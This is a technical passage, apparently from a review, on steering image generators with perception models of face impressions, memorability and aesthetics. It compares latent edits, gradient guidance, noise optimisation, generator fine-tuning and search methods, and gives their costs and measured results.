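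Holding t constant means the face must move 4.2 units instead of 3. The closer the two directions are to parallel or opposite, the longer the move. If the predictions for trustworthiness and dominance correlated at −0.81 and the latent coordinates were independent and equally spread, raising one trait while holding the other constant would take a move 1.7 times as long as raising it alone.

The projection holds the trait's predicted rating constant, but people's impressions of the trait may still change because the vector t is estimated from noisy ratings. If impressions of the trait in the example actually followed (1, 0.6), the controlled edit would raise them by 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 points. Impressions may also depend on combinations of features that no linear model contains. A researcher who claims to have controlled for a trait should therefore ask people to rate that trait too.

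The projection also doesn't control for traits that nobody thought to include. In *Revealing Hidden Gender Biases in Competence Impressions of Faces*, faces that a model made look more competent also varied in attractiveness. A second version that controlled for attractiveness worked, but people saw the resulting faces as more confident and more masculine. This was a discovery for psychologists studying stereotypes, but it is another off-target change for someone who wants to change competence alone. Oh (2023) has since built and tested models of trustworthiness that control for attractiveness.

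Sobieszek argues that moving along the gradient keeps all other features constant, because their directions are perpendicular to it in latent space. Earlier work on the same kind of generator contradicts this, showing that perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent changes in the picture. For *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces, scored them with an attribute classifier and fitted a linear boundary between the highest- and lowest-scoring 10,000 for each attribute. In PGGAN, an older generator, making a face older also tended to make it male, and subtracting the gender direction largely fixed this. In the second latent space of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, nearly all the directions were already perpendicular, so subtracting one from another changed little, but ageing a face still tended to add glasses. Peterson and colleagues made their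 edits in the corresponding space of StyleGAN2.

### GANalyze and memorability

Before the face models, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, had used a straight-line edit to study what makes pictures memorable. Their perception model, MemNet, predicts memorability from an image's pixels, so they couldn't read a direction off its weights. They had to learn one through the generator, BigGAN, which makes an image from a latent vector z and a class label y such as "cheeseburger". The edit is z + αθ, where α is the requested change in predicted memorability and θ is a single direction used for every image. Training chose θ to minimise the average of

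[A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α)]²

where G is the generator and A is MemNet. The training set had 400,000 random latent vectors, each with a random class and a value of α between −0.5 and 0.5. On new images, the predicted score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, so the edits achieved about two-thirds of the requested change even on the perception model's own scale.

Goetschalckx and colleagues then tested people's memory of the images directly. They made 1,500 sets of five versions of an image, with α from −0.2 to 0.2, and showed each image for 0.6 seconds in a long stream. Participants pressed a key when they recognised a repeat, which came 34 to 139 images after the first showing. No participant saw two versions of the same image. The hit rate rose at every step of α. The fitted coefficient was 1.92 in log odds per unit of α, or about 0.19 for each step of 0.1 (the paper's "0.01" appears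 to be a slip). At that rate, if half of viewers recognised an image at α = −0.2, about 68% would recognise it at α = 0.2.

The edits also made objects larger, rounder and more central, and colours brighter. To test how much size alone mattered, the researchers trained another direction that only enlarged the object, with a range chosen to look similar. Enlarging the object also improved memory, but the fitted effect over the full range was less than a quarter as large. More memorable versions were no easier to tell from real photographs, so strangeness probably doesn't explain the result. The memory result is stronger evidence than a rise in MemNet's score because it measures the human behaviour that MemNet was supposed to predict.

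Later researchers have extended the idea to text-to-image generators. *CogBlender* (2026) steers memorability and three dimensions of emotion: valence, arousal and dominance. Dominance here means a sense of control, not how dominant a face looks.

### A curved path that preserves identity

A straight line is the simplest route through latent space, and it can change who a person appears to be. *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022), a survey, contrasts it with nonlinear methods, which let the latent vector follow a curve. Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions*, built such a method for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. They trained a network φ to give the latent vector a velocity that depends on its current position and on the trait score S. The path from one latent vector to another is the sum of these small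 movements:

z(t₁) = z(t₀) + ∫ φ(z(t), t, S) dt

Different faces can therefore move in different directions for the same requested change. To preserve identity, the researchers sampled 300,000 latent vectors and found the 80 directions along which the vectors varied most. A second term in the training loss penalises changes along the first four of these directions. Its weight is 0.05, because larger weights preserved identity better but weakened the edits.

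With this term, identity similarity, measured by a face-recognition network, rose from 0.81 to 0.94 for trustworthiness edits to one set of photographs. A measure of visible change fell from 0.26 to 0.16 on the same images, so some of the gain in similarity probably came from changing the faces less.

Roygaga and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 54 participants compared original and edited faces, with three people judging each pair. A majority saw the intended change in 48% to 67% of pairs, depending on the trait and on whether the faces were real or synthetic. For trustworthiness in real photographs, the majority saw the intended change in 52% of pairs and the opposite change in 24%. In the remaining pairs, the change was not visible or the judges disagreed. The method therefore moves impressions in the intended direction more often than not, but a single edit is far from certain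 to work.

In the second study, 27 people judged whether two faces showed the same person. A majority said yes for 86% of trustworthiness pairs, 73% of attractiveness pairs and 60% of dominance pairs. The faces in each pair were only one step of 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so larger edits may preserve identity less well. The researchers state that this study used the version with the identity term, but they don't say so for the first study, so the two studies may have tested different edits.

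It is also unclear how much the curve helps. Roygaga and colleagues compared their edits with the images that Peterson and colleagues had released:

| Trait | Identity similarity, real faces: straight line / curve | Identity similarity, synthetic faces: straight line / curve |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.962 / 0.935 | 0.908 / 0.922 |
| Dominance | 0.957 / 0.894 | 0.880 / 0.868 |
| Attractiveness | 0.962 / 0.896 | 0.880 / 0.891 |

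The straight-line edits preserved identity better on real faces for all three traits, although they changed the pictures less. Results on synthetic faces were mixed. The comparison doesn't show which method is better because it lacks human ratings of both at the same strength.

A nonlinear path can also learn the biases in its training data. When the training photographs included children, raising trustworthiness or lowering dominance often made faces look younger. Training on adult faces reduced this effect. The edits also associated darker skin and chubby faces with lower trustworthiness and attractiveness. An identity term only partly prevents such changes, because it penalises only the directions it covers.

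### Latent vectors far from typical values

The predicted rating, w₀ + w·z, has no upper limit. If ‖w‖² = 4, adding βw to z with β = 30 raises a face's predicted rating from 50 to 170 on a 100-point scale. The generator will still produce an image, but it will be unlike anything the raters judged.

How far an image can reasonably be moved depends on where latent vectors usually lie. If each coordinate is an independent standard normal number, as in StyleGAN2's first latent space, a vector's position along any direction is also standard normal. Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one in a million random vectors lie more than 5 units from the middle along a given direction. In the worked example, a 6-point rise moves an average face 3 units, to a position that about one random face in 740 exceeds. A 12-point rise moves it 6 units, to a position that only about one in a billion exceeds.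 The second latent space has no such simple distribution, but one can compute w·z for several thousand random faces and check whether the edited face falls within their range.

Shen and colleagues found that small edits worked well, but edits beyond a certain distance made the face look like a different person. In StyleGAN's first latent space, large pose changes also altered skin colour, while the second space was more robust. The effect of large edits also depends on the trait. Peterson and colleagues could make faces much thinner or fatter than any in their dataset and keep them realistic, but large increases in happiness produced convincing caricatures.

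Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, explain the loss of quality by the density of latent vectors. Where few training examples lie, the generator has had little practice, so its images are more likely to contain distortions. They measure the density around a latent vector z by comparing it with N reference vectors zᵢ:

D(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

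With σ = 20, the value used in the study, a reference vector 20 units away contributes 0.61 to the sum and one 60 units away contributes 0.01. As a StyleGAN2 face moved further along a pose direction, its density fell and distortions appeared. Users can compute the density before generating an image and use it to limit β. The evidence is mostly visual examples, and low density doesn't always mean low quality. In a set of medical images, the ones with the lowest density were mostly blank and not visibly degraded.

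Requesting a large change can distort a face or produce no visible change. When Roygaga and colleagues lowered trustworthiness by 0.4 on their 0–1 scale, one face became distorted and no longer looked like the same person. For some edits between +0.2 and +0.4, they found no identifiable difference. They attribute both failures to targets that may fall outside the scale, and suggest limiting targets to values between 0 and 1.

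## Following the perception model's gradient

Peterson and colleagues could read a steering direction off their fitted weights because their perception models take the latent vector itself as input. Most perception models take pixels, or features computed from pixels, so the direction that raises the predicted rating fastest differs from one output to the next. The chain rule gives that direction:

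∇ᵤR(G(u)) = Jᵀ · ∇ₓR

Here ∇ₓR describes how the predicted rating changes with a small change in each pixel of the output x, and J, the generator's Jacobian, describes how each pixel changes with each number in u. Backpropagation computes their product by working backwards from the rating through the perception model and then the generator. Both models must be differentiable, and the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass has used them.

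Sending the gradient through a generator restricts the changes to ones the generator can produce. Adding ∇ₓR directly to the pixels would be simpler, but Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* that pixel gradients can raise the score without visibly changing the picture.

### Latent vectors and prompt embeddings

For a generator that makes its output in one pass, such as StyleGAN2, gradient steering is a short loop:

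1. Generate an output from the current latent vector.
2. Compute its predicted rating, minus a penalty for departing from the original output.
3. Backpropagate the result to the latent vector.
4. Move the latent vector a small step in the direction that raises the result, and return to step 1.

Each round costs one forward and one backward pass. The loop works well only if the perception model's slope is reliable, and a 2025 project on facial beauty ran into trouble here. Nguyen and Htin (2025), in *Regression Guided Strategy to Automated Facial Beauty Optimization through Image Synthesis*, used an encoder and then a gradient loop to find a StyleGAN2 latent vector that reproduced a given photograph. Their perception model combined features from two face-recognition networks and learned from 5,500 faces that 60 volunteers had rated from 1 to 5. In cross-validation its predictions correlated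 at 0.93 with the mean ratings, and the average error was 0.19 points. They still gave up on its gradient for the beauty step, because the model's noisy outputs hindered convergence. They switched to CMA-ES, a search method that needs only scores, and minimised

β₁ · max(D, θ) + β₂ · (5 − R)²

where D is the visual difference from the original photograph. Differences smaller than θ cost nothing extra, which leaves the search some freedom to edit the face. The resulting faces had clearer skin and neater hair, but this is the researchers' own description, and they asked nobody to rate the results.

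A perception model can have a small average error and still have a useless gradient. Suppose human ratings follow H(u) = 3u and the perception model computes R(u) = 3u + 0.1 · sin(100u). The error never exceeds 0.1 points, but the slope of R is 3 + 10 · cos(100u), which swings between −7 and 13 and has the wrong sign at about 40% of points. Cross-validation measures the accuracy of R, not of its slope, so anyone planning to use gradients should first plot R along a few short lines in latent space. If the curve is jagged, averaging the gradient over slightly different crops or copies of the image smooths it.

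The same loop can change a prompt embedding. With a diffusion model, each round needs a full run of denoising steps, so this takes about as much compute as optimising the starting noise. But an embedding can be reused for other pictures if each round averages the gradient over several starting noises. An embedding fitted to a single noise may work only with that noise.

### Starting noise

A diffusion model with a fixed prompt and no added noise turns each starting noise into exactly one picture, so the starting noise can play the part of StyleGAN2's latent vector. The difficulty is memory. Wallace and colleagues estimate that storing the activations of 50 denoising steps would take nearly a terabyte. Their method, DOODL, avoids this with a sampler that can run exactly in reverse, so that the computer reconstructs each intermediate array during the backward pass instead of storing it. One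 round of DOODL goes as follows:

1. Run all 50 denoising steps from the current noise and decode the picture.
2. Score 16 random crops and backpropagate the average to the starting noise.
3. Cap each entry of the gradient at 0.001, combine it with the previous rounds' gradients and add the result to the noise, along with a little fresh randomness.
4. Rescale the noise to the length it had at the start.

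The rescaling matters because the network learned to denoise vectors of nearly the same length, and its predictions may be badly wrong at other lengths. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, starts a 512-pixel image from a vector of 16,384 standard normal numbers. The vector's length is almost always close to √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all random draws lie in a thin shell around the origin. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but a random draw will practically never land near it.

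Keeping the noise vector's length at 128 doesn't ensure that it resembles a random draw. A vector whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 also has length 128, but the entries of a random draw average almost exactly 0. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore cut the noise into short blocks and check whether the blocks' mean and covariance are plausible for standard normal numbers. They repeat the check after randomly reshuffling the entries, and use the logarithm of the resulting probability bound as a penalty in the quantity that steering maximises.

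Without the penalty, 50 gradient steps with average brightness as the score turned the duck white for the prompt "black duck". The penalty kept animals closer to their prompted colour at the same brightness. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the score, the penalty stopped the scores from two auditors, HPSv2 and PickScore, from falling as the aesthetic score rose. *MIRA* (2025) notes that noise optimisation by design produces images that the generator normally would not. A perception model's judgement is less reliable on such images, so the penalty lowers the risk without removing it.

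Tang and colleagues also use a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and they optimise all this noise along with the starting array. This gives the method far more numbers to adjust, and the score rises faster. On one A800 graphics processor, the mean aesthetic score went from 5.37 without steering to 5.75 after one minute per image, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five. Using 20 denoising steps instead of 50 raised the one-minute score to 6.77. Gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations when they are needed, keeps memory use under 15 GB.

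If the perception model returns only scores, as a model behind a paid interface might, Tang and colleagues can still use most of this method. They estimate ∇ₓR by perturbing the noise slightly, generating several variants and comparing their scores, then backpropagate this estimate through the generator exactly. Optimizing with the estimate took many more steps than with the true gradient.

Those aesthetic scores are all predictions, but Wallace and colleagues also had people compare pictures steered with the same aesthetic predictor, using 8 prompts and 16 starting noises for each. Ten raters per pair chose the picture they thought most people would prefer. DOODL's picture beat the unsteered one in 58% of pairs and lost in 31%. Against a method that takes less computation and corrects each denoising step, it won 48% and lost 45%, a difference of about four pairs in 128 that could easily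 be chance. The researchers suggest that the predictor gives high scores to vivid colour and contrast, which can be increased without a precise gradient. They also observed that DOODL warped objects more often. So using the exact gradient of the finished picture took more computation but didn't clearly produce pictures that people preferred to the other method's.

### Correcting each denoising step

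Guidance steers during a single run of the sampler instead of repeating the whole run. Its formula follows from the steered distribution introduced earlier, p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(λR(x)), with λ standing for 1/α. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the unknown constant of proportionality:

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x) + λ∇R(x)

A diffusion model supplies the first term on the right for noisy images, because its noise prediction ε̂ satisfies ∇ log qₜ(xₜ) = −ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ). The second term needs more care, because steering acts on the noisy array xₜ while R applies to the clean image x₀. If one adds noise to every image in the steered distribution, the density of the noisy arrays is

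pₜ(xₜ) ∝ qₜ(xₜ) · E[exp(λR(x₀)) | xₜ]

The expectation averages over all the clean images that could lie under xₜ. Computing it would mean finishing the picture many times at every step, so guidance methods put a single picture in place of the average, the clean estimate x̂₀. The logarithm of exp(λR(x̂₀)) is λR(x̂₀). Write gₜ for the gradient of R(x̂₀) with respect to xₜ, and the corrected noise prediction becomes

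ε̂′ = ε̂ − λ√(1 − aₜ) · gₜ

The sampler then takes its usual step with ε̂′ instead of ε̂. For a requested value c, the score −(R − c)² has the gradient 2(c − R)∇R, so the correction shrinks as the prediction R nears c. ScoreDial's correction also depends on the remaining error.

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) generalises this formula to work with ready-made networks, including face recognisers and object detectors. The method replaces λ√(1 − aₜ) with an adjustable strength. Because the guided pictures often had artefacts, it also adds noise back after a step and repeats the step several times, which gives the sampler more chances to produce a picture that is realistic and matches the target. Repeating each step eight times makes sampling take roughly eight times as long.

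### Through the denoiser or around it

Since x̂₀ is itself an output of the network, computing gₜ means backpropagating through the network at every step. By the chain rule, gₜ is the gradient of R at the clean estimate, multiplied by the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. For an ideal denoiser, this derivative has an informative form:

∂x̂₀/∂xₜ = (√aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

The covariance describes how the possible finished images still differ. Suppose the noisy array already determines the outline of a head but not the expression. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance then suppresses changes to the outline and keeps changes to the mouth. This helps explain Bansal and colleagues' finding that differentiating through the denoiser kept images realistic, sometimes so strongly that the images missed the goal. Increasing the guidance strength to compensate tended to make the process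 unstable.

The alternative is to correct only the clean estimate:

x̂₀′ = x̂₀ + η∇R(x̂₀)

and to continue as if the network had predicted x̂₀′. No gradient passes through the denoiser. Bansal and colleagues use a version of this as a supplement, taking several cheap gradient steps on the clean estimate and translating the total change back into a noise prediction. He, Murata and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, or MPGD, made the shortcut the basis of their method. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) describes the gradient through the network as the bottleneck that MPGD bypasses, and He and colleagues report speeds up to 3.8 times those of earlier methods with the same number of steps.

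Without the covariance, the correction is not confined to plausible variations, and the clean estimate can drift towards unrealistic images. MPGD counters this with a pretrained autoencoder, which can represent realistic images well but unrealistic ones only poorly. A generator that works in an autoencoder's compressed space is already partly protected, although the gradient must still pass through the decoder if the perception model takes pixels as input.

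### Why early estimates mislead the perception model

Both kinds of guidance rely on the perception model's score for an unfinished picture. Suppose that, at a noisy step, the finished face is equally likely to smile, with a predicted rating of 70, or to frown, with a predicted rating of 40. The clean estimate averages the two faces, which smears the mouth, and the perception model might rate it 48. With λ = 0.1, the derivation requires 10 · log((e⁷ + e⁴)/2), or about 64.

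Part of this gap would remain even if the perception model were perfect, because the rating of an averaged picture isn't the average of the individual pictures' ratings. The rest comes from the training data, which contain no human ratings of smeared mouths. The gradient can then point towards removing the blur in whatever way raises the predicted rating, which may have little to do with trustworthiness.

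*ExpertGen* (2025), a study of text-to-face generation, describes guidance as unreliable at most time steps for this reason and notes that existing methods compensate with complicated optimisation. Tang and colleagues tested a version that averages over 100 random guesses at the finished image. Its images had a mean aesthetic score of 5.22, compared with 5.37 for unsteered images. But Jeon and Kim raised the mean PickScore from 22.4 to 24.7 over 25 steps on SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the plain gradient of the clean estimate's score. The strength of the correction and the choice of scorer evidently matter a great deal.

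One remedy is to train the perception model on noisy images. This requires no new raters, because each rated face can supply many noisy versions that keep its original rating. A model that minimises squared error on these images learns to predict the average rating of the finished faces compatible with a noisy one. For small λ, this is close to what the derivation needs. However, the perception model relies on features from an image-recognition network, and a network trained on clean pictures may extract few useful features from noisy ones. Bansal and colleagues cite a project that solved this by retraining CLIP from scratch on noisy images, which was very expensive.

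Another option is to begin guidance later, when the estimate is sharper. By then the composition is largely fixed, so a late start works better for changing skin texture or colour than the shape of a face.

### Guidance from a model of human similarity

In *Human-Aligned Generative Perception*, Titikhsha, Kulkarni and Muthaiah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University tried guiding three generators with a small model of human perception. They trained the network on 1.4 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. It matched people's choices 69% of the time, compared with 49% for VGG16 and 33% for guessing. The network measures how similar two pictures look, so they aimed to make the output resemble a reference picture, such as a moulded Eames chair, while the prompt asked for pink metal.

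At each step, the method decodes the current array, measures the result's distance from the reference in the perception model, and moves the array a fixed distance α down the gradient. It decodes the noisy array, not the clean estimate, so in the early steps the perception model receives input even less suitable than a blurry picture. The implementation had two numerical problems that other users are likely to encounter. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gradients shrank to around 10⁻⁷ and partly vanished, so the researchers ran the decoder in 32-bit. Strong guidance pushed values far outside the normal range, so they clipped every entry to between −5 and 5.

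The generators responded differently:

| Generator | Distance without guidance | Distance with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| SiT-XL/2, a flow model | 0.362 | 0.139 at α = 2.5; 0.231 at α = 10 |
| PixArt-Σ, a diffusion model built on a transformer | 0.881 | 0.841 at α = 2.5; 0.887 at α = 5; 0.985 at α = 10 |

The researchers call α = 5 the best setting for PixArt-Σ, although it produced output slightly farther from the reference than the output without guidance. The method therefore clearly worked on only two of the three generators.

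The most useful finding is that Stable Diffusion kept the imposed shape once early guidance had established it, but SiT drifted back. In a separate test on SiT, the distance was 0.172 with guidance at every step, 0.328 when guidance stopped at step 10, and 0.366 when it stopped at step 20, the last being about the same as with no guidance. SiT, a flow model, recomputes its direction from the current array at every step, and after guidance ended the remaining steps moved the output back towards an ordinary folding chair.

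Titikhsha and colleagues conclude that flow models need continuous guidance. This is sensible advice for SiT, but their results are weak evidence about flow models in general, because they come from one model that also differs from Stable Diffusion in architecture and training data. They report no sample sizes for the distances, and they measured the result with the same model that supplied the gradient, without an auditor or human raters. Anyone using a flow model can check for drift with little extra compute by recording the predicted rating of the clean estimate after guidance stops.

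### What an exact gradient costs now

In Jeon and Kim's measurements from November 2026, FLUX.2-klein-4B, a current flow model that needs only four steps, took 0.61 seconds to make a 512-pixel image on one RTX A6000 GPU. Guidance with the exact gradient took 2.75 seconds, including 1.13 seconds for backpropagation through the generator and 0.98 seconds for running the decoder and the perception model forwards and backwards.

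RadAG, their own method, shortens the backward pass through the generator. It works on the attention logits, the numbers that determine how much each part of the picture draws on every other part, in a single late block of the network. Each step has four stages:

1. Make the normal prediction v and score its clean estimate.
2. Backpropagate only as far as the logits of the chosen block, the 22nd of 25.
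3. Shift those logits in the direction that lowers the score, and rerun the last four blocks to get a deliberately worse prediction, v_adv.
4. Step away from the worse prediction by using v + w(v − v_adv).

Jeon and Kim prove that, for small shifts, the last stage raises the score of the clean estimate by w times the amount that the shift lowered it. Backpropagation through the generator fell to 0.19 seconds and the total time to 1.91 seconds. The decoder and the perception model, which RadAG doesn't speed up, take half of the remaining time. A smaller perception model, or one that reads the compressed array directly, would reduce the time further.

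RadAG does not always save memory or much time. Its peak memory for a batch of four images was 35.8 GiB, slightly more than the 35.1 GiB for exact guidance. On SDXL, it took 39.4 seconds, compared with 40.0 for exact guidance, because the path from the score back to the chosen block still crosses half of SDXL's network. Its PickScore there was also slightly lower. On FLUX.2-klein-4B, RadAG raised mean PickScore from 22.9 to 25.3, while exact guidance reached only 23.0. Scores from three auditors also rose with RadAG. Jeon and Kim did not have people compare the images.

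Some recent flow methods approximate the derivative of the clean estimate with the identity, which is in effect MPGD's shortcut. Another estimates the derivative's effect from one extra forward pass.

### Changing the generator's weights

The remaining place for the gradient to act is the generator itself. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which repeats four steps over many prompts:

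1. Draw a prompt and a starting noise, and run the sampler to the end.
2. Score the finished picture.
3. Backpropagate the score through the sampler to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to raise the score.

The perception model rates only finished pictures, which avoids blurry estimates. To save memory, DRaFT uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition BA, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million entries, whereas B and A together have 8,000 if the inner dimension is 4.

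Differentiating through all 50 steps worked worse than differentiating through a few. The full gradient can explode. If each step multiplied it by 1.2, it would grow about 9,100-fold over 50 steps. Clark and colleagues used computation most efficiently by differentiating through only the last step, presumably because the same weights serve every step and an improvement learned at the end carries over. A variant of this method learned about twice as fast with 10% more computation by adding noise to the finished picture twice and averaging the gradients. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that the full gradient is unbiased but needs too much memory for large models, and that truncating it saves memory at some loss of accuracy. AlignProp, developed at about the same time, optimises the same objective by backpropagation.

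DDPO fine-tunes without any derivative of the perception model. It treats denoising as a series of random decisions, in which the network gives a probability for each next array xₜ₋₁. A standard identity, the policy gradient, then expresses the derivative of the average score in terms of those probabilities:

∇E[R(x₀)] = E[R(x₀) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)]

Both methods compute gradients with respect to the weights. Suppose two pictures for one prompt score 60 and 50. The reinforcement learning update subtracts their average from each score, then makes the decisions behind the first picture more probable and those behind the second less probable. Every decision in a picture gets the same credit, including early ones that had little to do with the score, so the estimate is noisy and the method needs many pictures. On the LAION predictor, DRaFT reached a given score more than 200 times faster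 than reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues estimate a smaller difference for whole training runs, 56 hours for DDPO and 12 for AlignProp, although AlignProp also finished with a higher score (8.94 against 7.18).

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) refine the policy-gradient approach in *Explore or Converge?* by dividing denoising into three stages and applying the preference score only in the middle one, when pictures have taken shape but can still change. They report scores about 27% higher and somewhat more varied pictures.

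Fine-tuning saves time when many images are needed. Noise optimisation took five minutes per image to reach an aesthetic score of 8.59, or 12 hours for 144 images. Beyond that number, AlignProp's single training run takes less time for a comparable score. The fine-tuned generator shifts one trait in one direction, but Clark and colleagues could weaken the effect by scaling down the LoRA weights, and could combine two scorers' effects by adding their LoRA weights together. During their training, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image, a failure that can't occur with single-image methods. Comparing pictures from different starting noises at saved checkpoints shows when the collapse begins.

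The table compares the options. The times come from different generators and processors, so they indicate orders of magnitude only.

| What the gradient changes | Access needed | Memory | Time | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector of a one-pass generator | Derivatives of generator and perception model | One generator pass | One forward and one backward pass per round | No |
| Prompt embedding of a diffusion model | Derivatives of both, through the whole sampler | Similar to starting noise | A full sampler run and backward pass per round | Yes, if fitted over many starting noises |
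| Starting noise | Derivatives of both, through the whole sampler | Under 15 GB with checkpointing | 1 to 5 minutes per image | No |
| Each denoising step, through the denoiser | Derivatives of both, and control of the sampler | About 35 GiB for four images | 2.75 seconds per image, against 0.61 unsteered | No |
| Clean estimate only | Derivatives of the perception model and any decoder, and control of the sampler | Lower, since the denoiser needs no backward pass | Up to 3.8 times faster than earlier guidance | No |
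| Weights, by backpropagation | Derivatives of both, and editable weights | Grows with the number of steps differentiated; typically 4 to 8 large processors | About 12 hours once, then normal speed | Yes |
| Weights, by policy gradient | Scores only, and editable weights | Typically 4 to 8 large processors | About 56 hours once, then normal speed | Yes |

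## Searching with the perception model as the score

Search methods differ mainly in how they use the perception model's scores to choose which candidate to try next. For a diffusion model, a candidate is usually the noise that generation starts from.

### Best of N

1. Draw N starting noises at random.
2. Run the generator on each.
3. Score the N outputs with the perception model.
4. Return the output with the highest predicted rating or, for a requested value c, the one whose predicted rating is nearest to c.

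If predicted ratings are normally distributed across candidates, we can calculate the expected result of the search in advance. The example assumes a mean rating of 50, a standard deviation of 5 and 30 denoising steps per picture.

| N | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best rating | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 300 |
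| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2 | 30,000 |

The first 9 extra pictures add 7.7 points, the next 90 add 4.8, and the next 900 add 3.7.

The gain from searching depends on the standard deviation of scores among candidates for a single prompt, which can be much smaller than the standard deviation across all pictures. In *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026), choosing the best of 400 candidates raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's mean ImageReward from −0.16 to 1.44. The best of 400 normal draws lies about 3 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain of 1.60 implies a standard deviation of only about 0.5 within a prompt, although ImageReward's overall standard deviation is close to 1. Rendering 20 pictures for a prompt and computing the standard deviation of their scores takes little compute and can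 be used to estimate what a longer search could gain.

The gains above are in predicted ratings. If predicted and human ratings are jointly normal with correlation ρ among the candidates, the expected gain in human ratings is ρ times the gain in predicted ratings, with both measured in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.6, choosing the best of 100 candidates gives an expected gain of 1.5 standard deviations in human ratings, compared with 2.5 in predicted ratings.

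Best of N also limits how strange the result can be. Each candidate is an ordinary draw from the generator, so selection can make any kind of output at most N times as common as before. If one face in 10,000 has a particular distortion, best of 100 returns such a face at most 1% of the time, even if the perception model gives the distorted faces the highest scores.

### Local search around one noise vector

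Best of N makes no use of earlier scores when it draws new candidates. The simplest method that does is zero-order search, which Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, describe as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector, the pivot.
2. Create N neighbours at a fixed distance from it.
3. Render and score them.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot and return to step 2.

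*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) gives the compute needed for k rounds as k × N × the number of denoising steps.

Creating neighbours by repeatedly adding noise to a vector gradually lengthens it. Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise vectors have a length of about 128, and adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry increases this to about 128.6. One such move is harmless, but 20 would bring the length to about 140, far outside the range of random draws. Replacing the vector z with √(1 − s²) · z + s · ε, where ε is fresh noise and s is the step size, avoids this drift.

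The evidence on whether local search beats best of N is mixed. Ma and colleagues gave both methods 2,880 denoising steps on FLUX.1-dev, enough for 96 pictures. Best of N raised mean ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.58, and local search with two neighbours per round raised it to 1.50. Schweiger and colleagues used 400 pictures per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and local search scored higher, at 1.50 against 1.44 for best of N. A local search that starts from a mediocre noise vector needs many rounds to make up for it, so the larger budget may explain why local search did better in the second study, though the generators also differ.

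### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on a whole population of noise vectors:

1. **Evaluation.** Render and score every member.
2. **Selection.** Choose parents, favouring high scores. In a tournament, the program draws a few members at random and the best of them becomes a parent.
3. **Crossover.** Combine pairs of parents into offspring.
4. **Mutation.** Add a little noise to the offspring, then return to step 1.

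Crossover can easily produce noise that the generator handles badly. Averaging two independent noise vectors, for example, gives a vector with a length of about 91 instead of the usual 128. Uniform crossover avoids this by taking each entry from one parent or the other at random. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) proves that if both parents are independent standard normal vectors, the child is one too. Parents chosen for their scores don't meet that condition exactly, and mutation adds length, so the researchers also kept mutations small, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

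Tan, He and colleagues, in *Dual-Seed Evolutionary Algorithm for Noise Optimization in Diffusion Models*, choose two parents from ten noise vectors, the one whose picture best matches the prompt according to CLIP and the one whose picture has the highest ImageReward. They blend the two in varying proportions, add fresh noise that shrinks each round, and rescale the results to plausible lengths. For mutation, they denoise a parent for a few steps with the prompt and then run the sampler backwards without it, which leaves traces of the prompt in the noise. The procedure runs for four rounds. The same design might suit face editing, with one parent chosen for trustworthiness and the other for its resemblance to the original person.

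Jajal and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm called CoSyNE with a population of 16 for 15 rounds. On 200 prompts, its best pictures averaged an ImageReward of 1.61, compared with 1.46 for local search and 1.41 for best of N. The median picture in its best population scored 1.38, compared with 0.38 for best of N, so the algorithm improved the whole population. But the pictures became very similar. The spread of scores started high and soon fell sharply, and larger tournaments sped up the fall. To get 16 different trustworthy-looking faces, it would therefore be better to run 16 separate searches than to keep one final population.

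The advantage also depends on the generator. On a version of PixArt-α distilled to run in a few steps, CoSyNE reached 1.69 and best of N reached 1.67.

### Evolution strategies and CMA-ES

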